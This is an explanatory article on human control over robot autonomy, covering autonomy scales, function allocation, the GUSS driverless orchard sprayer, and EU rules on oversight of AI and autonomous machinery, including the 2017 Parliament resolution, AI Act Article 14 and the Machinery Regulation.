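# Human control over robots' capabilities and autonomy, and the restriction of autonomous robots

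## Autonomy levels, human control and the kinds of restriction

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically with some independence from its user. The international standard ISO 8373 defines it as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", as Wang, Xu and colleagues note in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). Designers and users set that degree by dividing the work between person and machine, while legislators and regulators set it by forbidding some robots or attaching conditions to their use. A robot's autonomy is distinct from its capability, which is what it can do, such as lift, cut or drive, regardless of who decides when it does so. Its autonomy level is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task it does without a person's input.

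### A sprayer without a driver

The Global Unmanned Spray System, or GUSS, is a 24-foot diesel vehicle that drives between rows of orchard trees with nobody on board and blows chemicals onto them from a 600-gallon tank. According to *Global Unmanned Spray System*, a 2020 profile in the trade magazine *Unmanned Systems Technology*, a person makes most of the decisions before the engine starts. The operator downloads a satellite image of the orchard, marks its corners and enters the row spacing, and the software uses these to build a grid of driving lines. The operator then marks obstacles, draws no-drive and no-spray zones, and checks the map on the ground. The operator also sets the driving speed, engine speed, pump pressure and flow rate. The manufacturer, GUSS, adds that the operator assigns each sprayer its rows with the help of a route generator, and can then watch up to eight machines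 on a laptop in a pickup truck.

Most stops are automatic. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, halts the sprayer when it detects something within 15 feet ahead. If a power pole stands to one side of the row and leaves enough room, the sprayer drives around it. If the pole stands in the middle, the sprayer waits for the supervisor to arrive, switch it to manual and steer it past by remote control, which UST said takes about a minute. If everything else fails, a touch-sensitive bumper cuts the engine through a direct link that bypasses the software.

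A grower could tow the sprayer's tank, fan and nozzles behind a tractor with a driver and have the same spraying capability at a far lower autonomy level. The engineers chose not to let the sprayer swerve around the pole in the middle of the row because they did not want it turning sharply among the trees. To save money, the lidar covers only the front, so the software does not let the vehicle reverse on its own.

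Autonomy can bring a benefit separate from capability. John Deere's *New Herbicide GUSS sprayer to be available* (2022) presented removing the driver as a way to end that person's exposure to the chemical. Deere had an interest in selling the machine, which its dealers carried, and it has since bought GUSS, as AG Information Network of the West's *John Deere and GUSS* reports. Still, the mechanism is fairly clear, since a person who is not on the sprayer is not sitting in its spray.

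### What people and machines each do better

Engineers call the division of a task between people and machines function allocation. The usual starting point is a list in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report by a group of ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. They were planning research on air traffic control and wanted to work out, in general, what people and machines should each do. They judged people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation),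 and doing many things at once.

Some entries in Fitts and colleagues' list rested on measurements. In one experiment they cited, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft when they could see only their instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. The group acknowledged that other entries were little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. Machine learning, which draws general rules from examples, has since taken over much of the pattern perception and inductive reasoning that the group reserved for people.

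A less famous part of the report has held up better. Fitts and colleagues held that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. They also held that a controller can't take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic for some time beforehand. They therefore proposed, partly as a hypothesis for testing, that machines should monitor people instead of the reverse, for example with equipment that prevents anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Their view of human monitors matters for robots because many safety rules assume the opposite, that a person watching a machine will catch its mistakes.

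Fitts, the list's editor, wrote in 1962 that the attempt had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". Nehemiah Jordan objected a year later that comparing people with machines item by item leads engineers to design the person out, since a machine can eventually perform any function that someone can describe exactly. Another, practical difficulty is that automating one part of a job changes the parts that remain. A tractor driver who becomes a supervisor of eight sprayers no longer steers, but works from a laptop, handles fault alerts and coordinates refill trucks. Knowing how well people steer does little to help a designer predict how well they will do these new tasks.

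### Scales of autonomy

Fitts's list assigns each function to either the human or the machine, but in practice control comes in degrees. The best-known scale of these degrees comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed ways for people to operate the arms and sensors of remote underwater vehicles. It focused on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and can intervene, but does not steer each action.

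One example is a manipulator that T. L. Brooks was developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same period. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator moved the arm to the nut, recorded that position, and entered commands to grasp, turn 180 degrees and pull. If the arm then met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the program repeated the turn; otherwise it ended and returned control to the operator. The computer acted autonomously, but only for a short time and within a task that a person had laid out. The operator could interrupt at any point by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

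The scale has ten levels. In the form that later became standard, they run roughly as follows.

| Level | Division between person and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts with no help from the computer |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
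| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person |

Between levels 5 and 6, the effect of a person's silence changes from preventing an action to allowing it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, so the scale measures both authority and information.

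A single scale of autonomy gives one number to a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead separated four functions in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far, and stressed that automation changes human activity and can place new coordination demands on the operator.

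The orchard sprayer's level of autonomy differs across those four functions. It gathers information at a high level once it is moving, using satellite positioning, lidar and other sensors, although a person made and checked the map. Analysis is also high, except that the operator now tells the system which kind of tree it will meet, because early software mistook branches heavy with almonds for obstacles and stopped the vehicle. The choice of rows, speed and forbidden zones is low on the scale, perhaps at level 4 or 5 when the route generator drafts a plan for the operator to accept, while the decision to stop for an obstacle is at about level 7. Action is high, except that a person must do the reversing, refilling and difficult detours. A law that assigned the sprayer a single autonomy level would therefore misdescribe either how it plans routes or how it stops for obstacles.

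### When a team does better than its members

Dividing a task well between a person and a machine should produce a better result than leaving it all to either one. Complementarity means that the two together outperform the better of the two alone on the same task and measure, or T > max(H, M), where T, H and M are the performance of the team, the person alone and the machine alone. Chad Jenkins and Alexandra Peseri described this aim in Robohub's *Automation, not domination* (2014) as people and automation "working together to achieve better results than either could alone".

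A weaker claim, T > H, means only that the person does better with the machine than without it. Advertisements and studies often report this improvement, which is easy to mistake for complementarity. Suppose a farm worker correctly identifies 80 of 100 trees as diseased or healthy, a machine correctly identifies 90, and the worker with the machine's advice correctly identifies 85. The worker has improved, but the farm would have done better to let the machine judge alone.

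Whether a team can reach complementarity depends on how much the worker's and the machine's errors overlap. The worker in this example is wrong about 20 trees and the machine about 10. If they share only four of those errors, someone who always knew which to believe would get 96 trees right. If all ten of the machine's errors are among the worker's 20, the team can get at most 90 right, which is no better than the machine alone. Even when a gain is possible, the worker has to overrule the machine on the right trees to achieve it. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, reduces the gain, as does unwarranted distrust. Complementarity therefore has to be measured in each case, and many teams of people and machines have fallen short of it.

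### High automation with high control

The ten-level scale assumes that each step towards automation takes some control away from the person, and designers adopted that assumption along with the scale. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He called the scale "mind-limiting" and proposed two separate axes, one for computer automation and one for human control. A piano or a bicycle has high human control and low automation, which is what its user wants. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Shneiderman was most interested in systems that are high on both. A surgical robot can be one of these, because its automation lets the surgeon make finer incisions in hard-to-reach organs and so increases the surgeon's control.

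Shneiderman also described the dangers of excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control function relied on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the function, and pilots were not trained to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple device would have prevented. Aircraft designers guard against one such mistake with an interlock that keeps reverse thrust from engaging until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

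The framework still shapes teaching in the field. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) repeats the advice that designers should often pursue both goals together, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) treats the old trade-off as a false dichotomy. But there is no agreed way to measure human control, the framework's vertical axis. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on human control, whereas Shneiderman cites spell-checking as an example of design that carefully preserves the user's control. If specialists can disagree this much about a familiar tool, a manufacturer can claim that almost any product achieves both goals.

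A harder objection, made by Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*, is that autonomous systems act faster than people can react and reason in ways people often cannot follow, which makes direct supervision impossible. Shneiderman concedes that airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons leave no time for a person to intervene, and that such machines need extremely careful design, long testing and monitoring in use. The engineers who set the trigger exercise human control in advance, and the person present when the machine acts has none.

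Human control weakens as the number of machines grows, as well as with their speed. At 2.2 miles an hour, a speed that UST's profile mentions, the orchard sprayer crosses its 15-foot stopping distance in about 4.6 seconds. A driver in the seat could react in that time. A supervisor who divides attention equally among eight machines watches each one for only seven and a half minutes in the hour, and will usually be looking at another. Handling the stops afterwards is much easier. If each of the eight sprayers stops three times a day, the stops take 24 minutes in total at one minute each, or two hours if the supervisor has to cross the field and needs five minutes each time. High automation and high human control can coexist, but in a fleet they do so mainly for decisions that can wait, such as those about routes and detours. The supervisor has almost no control over collisions.

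### Forms of restriction

The choices described so far belong to makers and users. The law can take some of these choices away through several kinds of restriction, which differ in what they still allow.

| Form | What the rule does | What it could mean for an orchard sprayer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids a kind of robot or a use of it, whatever its safety record | No robot may spray pesticide |
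| Operator mandate | Requires a person at the controls, on board or nearby while the robot works | Someone must ride on the sprayer or stay within sight of it |
| Permit system | Requires official approval before anyone tests or uses the robot | The maker must submit test results before the first sale |
| Operating limits | Sets conditions on where, when, how fast or near whom the robot may work | The sprayer may run only in closed orchards and below a set speed |
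| Design rule | Requires every robot of a kind to have, or to lack, a stated feature | Every sprayer must have a bumper that cuts the engine |
| Liability after harm | Makes the maker, owner or operator pay for an injury once it has happened | The maker or grower must compensate an injured worker |

A rule that requires a human operator can defeat the purpose of an autonomous machine without banning it, depending on where the operator must be. An autonomous orchard sprayer works as its makers intended if its supervisor may sit in a pickup at the edge of the orchard. If the supervisor must ride on the vehicle, the sprayer remains legal, but one person can no longer run eight of them, and someone must again work beside the spray. California's rule on tractors without an operator has raised this problem.

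Design rules and operating limits constrain the engineering more, and they often copy what careful manufacturers already do. GUSS, for instance, sells a safety vest that disables the sprayer's drive while the wearer is close, and a regulator could require such a device on every machine. The drawback is that a rule can remain after the reason for it disappears. A law against automatic reversing would make sense for a vehicle that senses only what is ahead of it, but not for one with lidar covering all sides.

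Permits put the burden of proof on the maker before anyone can be hurt. Liability lets makers and users choose the autonomy level but changes what a bad choice costs them. It works only if a court can establish what happened and who is responsible. Shneiderman recommends detailed audit trails, modeled on flight recorders, which would help establish what happened. To determine who is responsible, Liu and Xu rely on meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. It requires that people have enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a system for its actions to count as theirs. They argue that when nobody has such control, responsibility becomes ambiguous and accountability fails. Liability also does little when money cannot compensate for the injury or the responsible party cannot pay.

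### Two errors a rule can make

A rule can go wrong by allowing a harmful robot or by forbidding a beneficial one. Making the rule stricter makes the first error less likely but the second more likely, unless the regulator also learns more about the robot.

Whether a regulator should forbid a robot depends on the probability p that it does more harm than good, the loss a from allowing it if it is harmful, and the loss b from forbidding it if it is beneficial. Forbidding has the lower expected loss when pa > (1 − p)b, that is, when p > b/(a + b). If the loss from wrongly allowing a robot is nine times the loss from wrongly forbidding it, the regulator should forbid it when p is above 0.1. When the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, the threshold falls close to zero, which is the best argument for banning some machines before anyone has proved them dangerous.

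But the formula treats p as fixed, and the rule itself affects what anyone can learn about p. When a permitted robot injures someone, an accident report and perhaps a lawsuit link the victim's injury to the robot. Harm that a forbidden robot would have prevented leaves no comparable evidence. If a banned driverless sprayer would have spared an orchard worker years of chemical exposure, the worker's illness is recorded, if at all, as an ordinary hazard of farm work, and nobody connects it with the ban.

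A banned robot also builds up no safety record. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n hours without a serious accident, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below 3/n per hour. Showing that a robot has fewer than one serious accident per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without one. The robot cannot accumulate any of these hours where a ban applies, so supporters of the ban can accurately say that nobody has shown it to be safe.

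Regulators can partly avoid this problem by looking at places that allow the machine, or by permitting small trials and requiring the operators to publish every failure. Both methods have drawbacks, since conditions differ from place to place and a trial exposes people to the risk under study. Even where the machine is allowed, the evidence may be poor, because slow harms such as hearing loss or the decline of a skill may go unnoticed for years and companies have reasons not to disclose near misses.

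### Who should set the level

Much of the disagreement over robots is about who should make these choices. One position leaves them to designers and users, task by task. Jenkins and Peseri thought the useful questions were when automation is better than human effort, when it is worse, and how to combine the two. The answers will differ between a flight path and an emergency, or between an open row and a blocked one, and the people closest to the work know these differences best. Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues (2022), in *Human augmentation, not replacement*, add a condition on behalf of workers: technology empowers people when they keep the choice of action, and mechanizes them when they carry out the machine's choice. The condition exposes a weakness in the position, because "users" includes both the grower who buys the sprayer and the employee who works beside it. A choice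 that suits the buyer may put risks on the employee, or on a passer-by who had no say.

That gap is the main argument for having the public set firm limits. Liu and Xu would let machines make low-risk routine decisions alone, require human supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to people where the stakes are high, as with surgical robots and autonomous weapons. They also want society, not programmers, to decide questions such as whose safety a driverless car should put first. Firm limits protect people who never agreed to the risk, and they remain in force when competition gives companies a reason to relax them. Supporters of firm limits still have to answer the earlier objections that a person with the final decision may be too slow or inattentive to use it, and that setting a limit too early prevents people from gathering the evidence that might have justified loosening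 it.

A third view, and the literal reading of Fitts's list, is that machines should replace people wherever they perform better. The argument for it rests on human error. If a machine has fewer accidents than a person, insisting on the person means accepting additional injuries, and the injured gain nothing from a human having been in control. Fitts and colleagues wanted safety in air traffic control to depend primarily on machines rather than on human alertness. They also noticed that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose the skill to fly by hand. Part of the machine's advantage then comes from the pilot's loss of skill, which becomes a problem when the machine fails. Which of the two performs better also depends on the measure, since a robot with a lower average accident rate can still fail in ways that no person would, or shift the remaining accidents onto different people.

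The three positions differ most clearly in how checkable facts affect them. Good evidence that a machine is safer, gathered under the conditions in which people will use it, strengthens the case for replacement. The case for an operator mandate is stronger or weaker depending on whether evidence shows that human supervisors catch the machine's errors. Accident rates cannot settle whether the people who bear the risk should have had a say.

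## European guidance on robots and the laws that followed it

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked for robots that complement people and stay under human control. Two EU laws, one on artificial intelligence and one on machinery, now set fairly precise design rules for human control, but neither requires robots to complement people.

### The resolution of 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a non-binding resolution. Parliament generally cannot propose EU legislation, so its members used the resolution to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, for a draft law. Parliament passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its summary, also titled *Civil law rules on robotics*.

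In paragraph 3, Members stressed that robot technology "should focus on complementing human capabilities and not on replacing them". They also called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". This requirement has no exception for machines that are very safe or very fast. Neither clause specifies which humans, so the wording could fit a designer, an owner, a worker beside the machine or a public authority.

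For care work, Members described a division of labour in which robots take over automated tasks so that staff have more time for diagnosis and planning, and people remain the source of human contact. Members did not define "complementing" or ask for complementarity in the measurable sense. A care home could follow their advice without anyone checking whether the residents did better.

The resolution also defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Under a literal reading of this definition, no robot could be both autonomous and under human control at all times. The paragraphs on particular machines suggest a more workable approach, in which control means planning beforehand and having a real chance to refuse or take over. For surgery, members wanted "supervised autonomy", in which a human surgeon makes the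 initial plan and the final decision on carrying it out. For cars, they pointed out that much depends on how quickly a driver reacts in an unplanned takeover, and asked industry for realistic figures.

Parliament also worried about restricting robots too much. In the preamble, it asks legislators to consider the legal and ethical effects of robots "without stifling innovation", and recommends the gradual, cautious approach of Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration. It wanted each robot to need testing, certification and approval in only one member state, and common criteria for choosing places for experiments with robots. Those experiments were to follow the precautionary principle, which means guarding against possible harm before it has been proved.

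One clause of the preamble goes further and states that the rules "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics". This is hard to reconcile with the resolution's annex, which would deliberately affect research by requiring designers to get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. The contradiction did little damage because the annex was only a proposal, but any binding version would have had to drop either the clause or the review requirement.

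### The code for engineers and the licences

The annex proposes a Charter on Robotics, made up of a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. The licences are lists of principles, with no procedure for issuing or revoking them. The engineers' code is voluntary.

Its four main principles come from medical ethics: act in people's best interests, do no harm, respect autonomy, and distribute the benefits fairly. Autonomy here means a person's capacity to make an informed, uncoerced decision about the terms of interaction with a robot. Engineers should also remain accountable for the effects of their robots and promptly disclose dangers to the public.

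The code's most technical idea is reversibility, which it calls a necessary condition of controllability. A robot should have a model of which actions it can reverse and how to reverse them, so that a user can return to the last good stage of the work. This principle suggests a design rule that the code does not state. A designer would let the robot act alone where its mistakes are reversible, such as putting a box on the wrong shelf, and require human approval or a physical barrier for actions that could have irreversible results, such as crushing someone's foot.

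Under the licence for designers, robots should have "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", behave predictably, be identifiable as robots, and make decisions in steps that an investigator can reconstruct. Users may expect a robot to perform the tasks it was explicitly designed for. They should know that it has limits, respect other people's privacy, and never modify it to function as a weapon. The users' licence does not oblige anyone to watch the robot, so keeping robots under human control at all times would have depended almost entirely on what designers built.

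Members of the European Parliament thought that liability should depend on the instructions a robot had received and its degree of autonomy, so that longer training would mean more responsibility for the trainer. They also asked the Commission to examine a special legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. That suggestion is in tension with the engineers' code, which treats humans, not robots, as the responsible agents.

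### Other guidance on who decides

In January 2017, a conference at Asilomar in California had produced a shorter principle on human control, one of 23 on artificial intelligence. Under it, people should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" in pursuit of goals that people have chosen. This is easier to satisfy than Parliament's principle because it requires control only over the act of delegating. Someone who knowingly hands over a decision has complied, even if they cannot take it back a second later.

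The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* in March 2018. The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks because in ethics autonomy means the capacity to set one's own norms and live by them, and it held that only people have this capacity. It argued that people must understand machines and keep control of them, because otherwise nobody can be morally responsible for what the machines do. The group therefore called for a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework.

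In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people and complex systems fail together, had approached the question from engineering. They addressed their three laws to the people responsible for robots, whereas the laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction instruct the robot not to injure people, to obey them and to protect itself. Murphy and Woods's first law forbids anyone to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires the robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles. The third requires the robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that this allows a smooth transfer of control and does not conflict with the first two laws.

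Under Murphy and Woods's last law, autonomy is a requirement as well as a risk. A drone that loses its radio link needs enough autonomy to hover or land. But if it hands back control in the middle of a steep turn, the operator, who does not know why it is turning, is less prepared than the drone to handle the emergency. The law therefore makes a robot's autonomy depend on how well it hands over control, which engineers can test.

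Frank Pasquale, a law professor, returned to Parliament's other demand in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), whose first law is that robots and AI should complement professionals and not replace them. He argues that doctors, teachers and similar workers do more than produce outputs, because they exercise judgement and answer to the people they serve, and that they should help decide how technology enters their field. The rule gives less guidance on whether a driverless warehouse vehicle may replace a forklift driver.

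These sources place their demands on different people.

| Guidance | Designers | Users and their organisations | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Build in a kill switch, traceable decisions and predictable behaviour | Know the robot's limits, respect privacy, do not turn it into a weapon | Adopt common definitions, a register and liability rules |
| Asilomar principle | Build systems that serve goals people have chosen | Decide which decisions to delegate, if any | No specific demand |
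| European Group on Ethics | Keep systems controllable and understandable | Remain morally responsible | Agree on a common ethical and legal framework |
| Murphy and Woods | Fit the robot's responses to people's roles and make handovers smooth | Deploy a robot only if the whole system meets the highest standards | Supply the legal standards that deployment must meet |
| Pasquale | Build tools that support professional judgement | Involve professionals in decisions about adoption | Steer law and funding towards complementing |

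The differences would matter if a surgical robot one day stitched better alone than with a surgeon directing it. A hospital that chose to delegate the stitching would satisfy the Asilomar principle, and Murphy and Woods could accept the choice if the surgeon could take over smoothly. Parliament would still want the surgeon to plan the operation and decide on its execution, and Pasquale would want the robot to support the surgeon. None of these positions specifies how much worse a patient's result may be to keep a person in charge, but a legislator who adopts Parliament's or Pasquale's has to decide that, at least implicitly.

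### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that performs safety functions in certain products, and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. Since July 2026 it no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, which includes most working robots, but it remains the model for the requirements that will. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, a provider (in effect the maker) must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must enable the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

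- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

The last of these abilities reflects Parliament's call for a kill switch, and the one before it reflects Parliament's interest in reversibility. The condition "at all times" has become a requirement for effective oversight while the system is in use, and that oversight must match the system's risk, level of autonomy and setting. The provider may build the oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to put in place, or do both. A stricter rule for remote biometric identification requires two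 competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

Most of Article 14 concerns the means given to overseers. It does not set a rate at which they must catch errors, and experiments on shared tasks give reason to doubt that overseers with those means will always succeed. The clause on automation bias requires especially little. A provider might comply by putting a warning in the training material, but a worker who knows about the bias can still give in to it at the end of a shift.

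### What the Machinery Regulation requires of autonomous machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive written on the assumption that a driver or operator would be responsible for a machine's movement. Machines with a ride-on driver may still travel only when the driver is at the controls. The regulation also creates a separate category, autonomous mobile machinery, for machines that in autonomous mode perform all their essential safety functions within their travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator".

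Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, through which a person watches it remotely and intermittently. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to present or impending danger that needs intervention. The machine must be unable to operate when the function is inactive. This resembles an operator mandate but is much looser than California's rule on driverless tractors, because the supervisor may be elsewhere and need not watch continuously.

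The Machinery Regulation also limits the supervisor, who may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function may work only when the supervisor can see the areas where the machine moves and works, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. A supervisor may not use it to switch off a sensor or hurry the machine past an obstacle. These limits guard against the excessive human control that worried Shneiderman. A maker who wants someone to steer the machine by remote control must provide a separate mode in which that person counts as a driver and the machine stops automatically if the driver loses control.

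It seems strange that, under this wording, the function must refuse even an order to stop if the camera fails and the supervisor can no longer see the area. Other clauses probably close this gap. A lost connection must not create a hazard, and a machine cannot operate without an active supervisory function, so the sensible design is a machine that stops by itself when it loses the camera feed. However, safety at the worst moment then depends on the machine's engineering, with no part for the supervisor.

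European law requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry sensors that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the maker's risk assessment calls for it. Machines that learn or act with varying autonomy must stay within their "defined task and movement space" and record their safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Makers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Fitts and colleagues recommended something similar after observing how poorly people keep watch.

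### When the laws apply to robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the boundary between the two laws and delayed the duties for high-risk AI, including Article 14, which were due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, including surgical robots. A surgical robot model already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly.

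Besides postponing obligations, the Digital Omnibus changed the law so that Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. It ordered the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission will do this by delegated act, a measure that changes the details of a law and takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, this makes the Machinery Regulation the primary framework for AI safety functions in machines (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

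The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, and machines that makers lawfully put on the market before then may still be sold. From that date until the delegated act applies, a new warehouse robot will have to meet the rules on supervision, detection and learning, but not the more detailed oversight requirements modelled on Article 14. The regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes. It also excludes cars and tractors, which have their own approval laws, but it covers equipment mounted on them.

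The Digital Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities, and to compliance becoming more burdensome than expected. This is evidence of a burden, but it doesn't show that any particular useful robot was kept off the market. Nobody can yet count the injuries prevented either, because the rules have not begun to apply. To provide better evidence, the Machinery Regulation requires member states to send the Commission data on accidents and serious near misses. The Commission can use these data to move a kind of machine into or out of the categories that need stricter assessment. It can also choose stricter assessment for a machine with a serious potential risk because existing methods for judging that risk are uncertain, a limited form of the precautionary principle. A general review is due by 20 July 2028.

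### A warehouse vehicle under both laws

Suppose a company makes a driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A laser scanner stops the vehicle when something blocks its path. A camera system trained with machine learning recognises people and slows the vehicle near them. Separate software plans the routes, and one person at a desk supervises twenty vehicles.

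The maker first has to classify the parts. The scanner and the camera system both perform safety functions because they exist to prevent injury. If the camera system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the maker cannot certify it without an independent assessment body. The regulation's definitions do not explain that phrase, and it is unclear whether it covers a network that stops learning before the vehicle leaves the factory. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that the consultancy IBF Solutions updated in November 2026, two months before the rules apply, reports that the Commission's guidance on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its drafting group and that the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

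A cautious maker might drop the camera and rely on the scanner, which the maker can certify itself if it follows the agreed technical standards. The vehicle would then be simpler and easier to verify, but it might be worse at telling a kneeling worker from a box if the camera was good at that. Calling the camera a convenience feature would not keep it from being a safety component, because the amended definition also covers parts whose malfunction endangers people. The route planner should stay outside the high-risk category if it only saves time and cannot override the scanner.

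Once the maker has settled the design, the duties and the remaining choices divide roughly as follows.

| Matter | What the maker must build | What the owner may still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Task and area | Controls that keep the vehicle within its defined task and movement space | Jobs and routes inside that space |
| People in the way | Sensors, a protected enclosure, or both, according to the risk assessment | Extra barriers, separate walkways, lower speeds |
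| Supervision | A live view and alerts, without which the vehicle cannot run | Who supervises, from where, and how many vehicles at once |
| Remote orders | Stop, start, and move to a safe position, and nothing else | When to give them |
| Learning | A block on any change of settings that could create danger | Harmless preferences, such as the order of deliveries |
| Records | Recording of safety-related decisions, kept for a year | Further records, within privacy and labour law |
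| AI oversight, by August 2028 | Means to understand, override and stop high-risk AI, as the Commission's delegated act will specify | Supervisors' training and shifts, within workplace safety law |

The vehicle also needs brakes that hold it at any load, speed and slope its maker allows for, and an emergency stop for its lifting gear. If it travels at 1.5 metres a second and the supervisor takes five seconds to notice an alert, find the right screen and press stop, it covers 7.5 metres in that time. The remote stop is useful when a vehicle is blocking a fire exit or behaving oddly, but it will rarely prevent a collision.

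The Machinery Regulation sets no ratio of vehicles to supervisors, so the owner decides how many vehicles each supervisor oversees. The regulation requires an active supervisory function and an adequate view, but it cannot guarantee that anyone is watching. For most high-risk AI, an article of the AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Digital Omnibus does not include that article among those the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The vehicle's owner is therefore subject mainly to general workplace safety law and any applicable national rules.

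If the owner also uses the fleet software to monitor warehouse staff or to assign them tasks based on their behaviour, the AI Act treats that use as high-risk. Article 14 and the deployer's duties will therefore apply to it directly from December 2027. The Act will then set competence requirements for whoever oversees that use, but only more general rules will cover the competence of the person supervising the vehicles.

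Under the Machinery Regulation, national governments may not keep a compliant machine off the market for reasons the regulation already covers, but they may set requirements to protect people while it is in use. A country could probably require marked walkways or trained supervisors. A rule that someone must ride on every autonomous vehicle would be harder to defend, because EU law allows the machine and the rule would make its autonomous mode pointless.

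### Whether control at all times is impossible or empty

Some researchers think constant human control is impossible. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about the Asilomar principle. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answered that people had in many ways already surrendered control, because they are too slow for events such as automated trading and cannot keep thousands of variables in mind. The psychologist Joshua Greene instead wondered what it would mean to violate the principle, since people build every AI system and switch it on, and so have in some sense delegated every decision it makes.

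If control means that a person could correct each action in time, almost no useful autonomous robot meets the requirement, but if it means only that someone once decided to let the robot act, every robot does, even one without brakes. Parliament's wording fits either reading, which may be one reason so many members could vote for it.

The usual reply is that people can exercise control through design and supervision, without directing each movement. Greene's own example was a walking robot. Nobody decides where each foot lands, but someone has decided to leave that to the machine as long as it doesn't conflict with a higher-level command. The reply works only if it excludes some machines, as the Machinery Regulation does. A vehicle fails the regulation's requirements if it can drive with its supervisory function off, leave its assigned area, or change its own safety settings in a dangerous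 way. None of these requirements depends on a person having superhuman reactions. The reply therefore resolves the dilemma fairly well for machines like the warehouse vehicle, but much of the control belongs to engineers who are not there when the vehicle meets a pedestrian.

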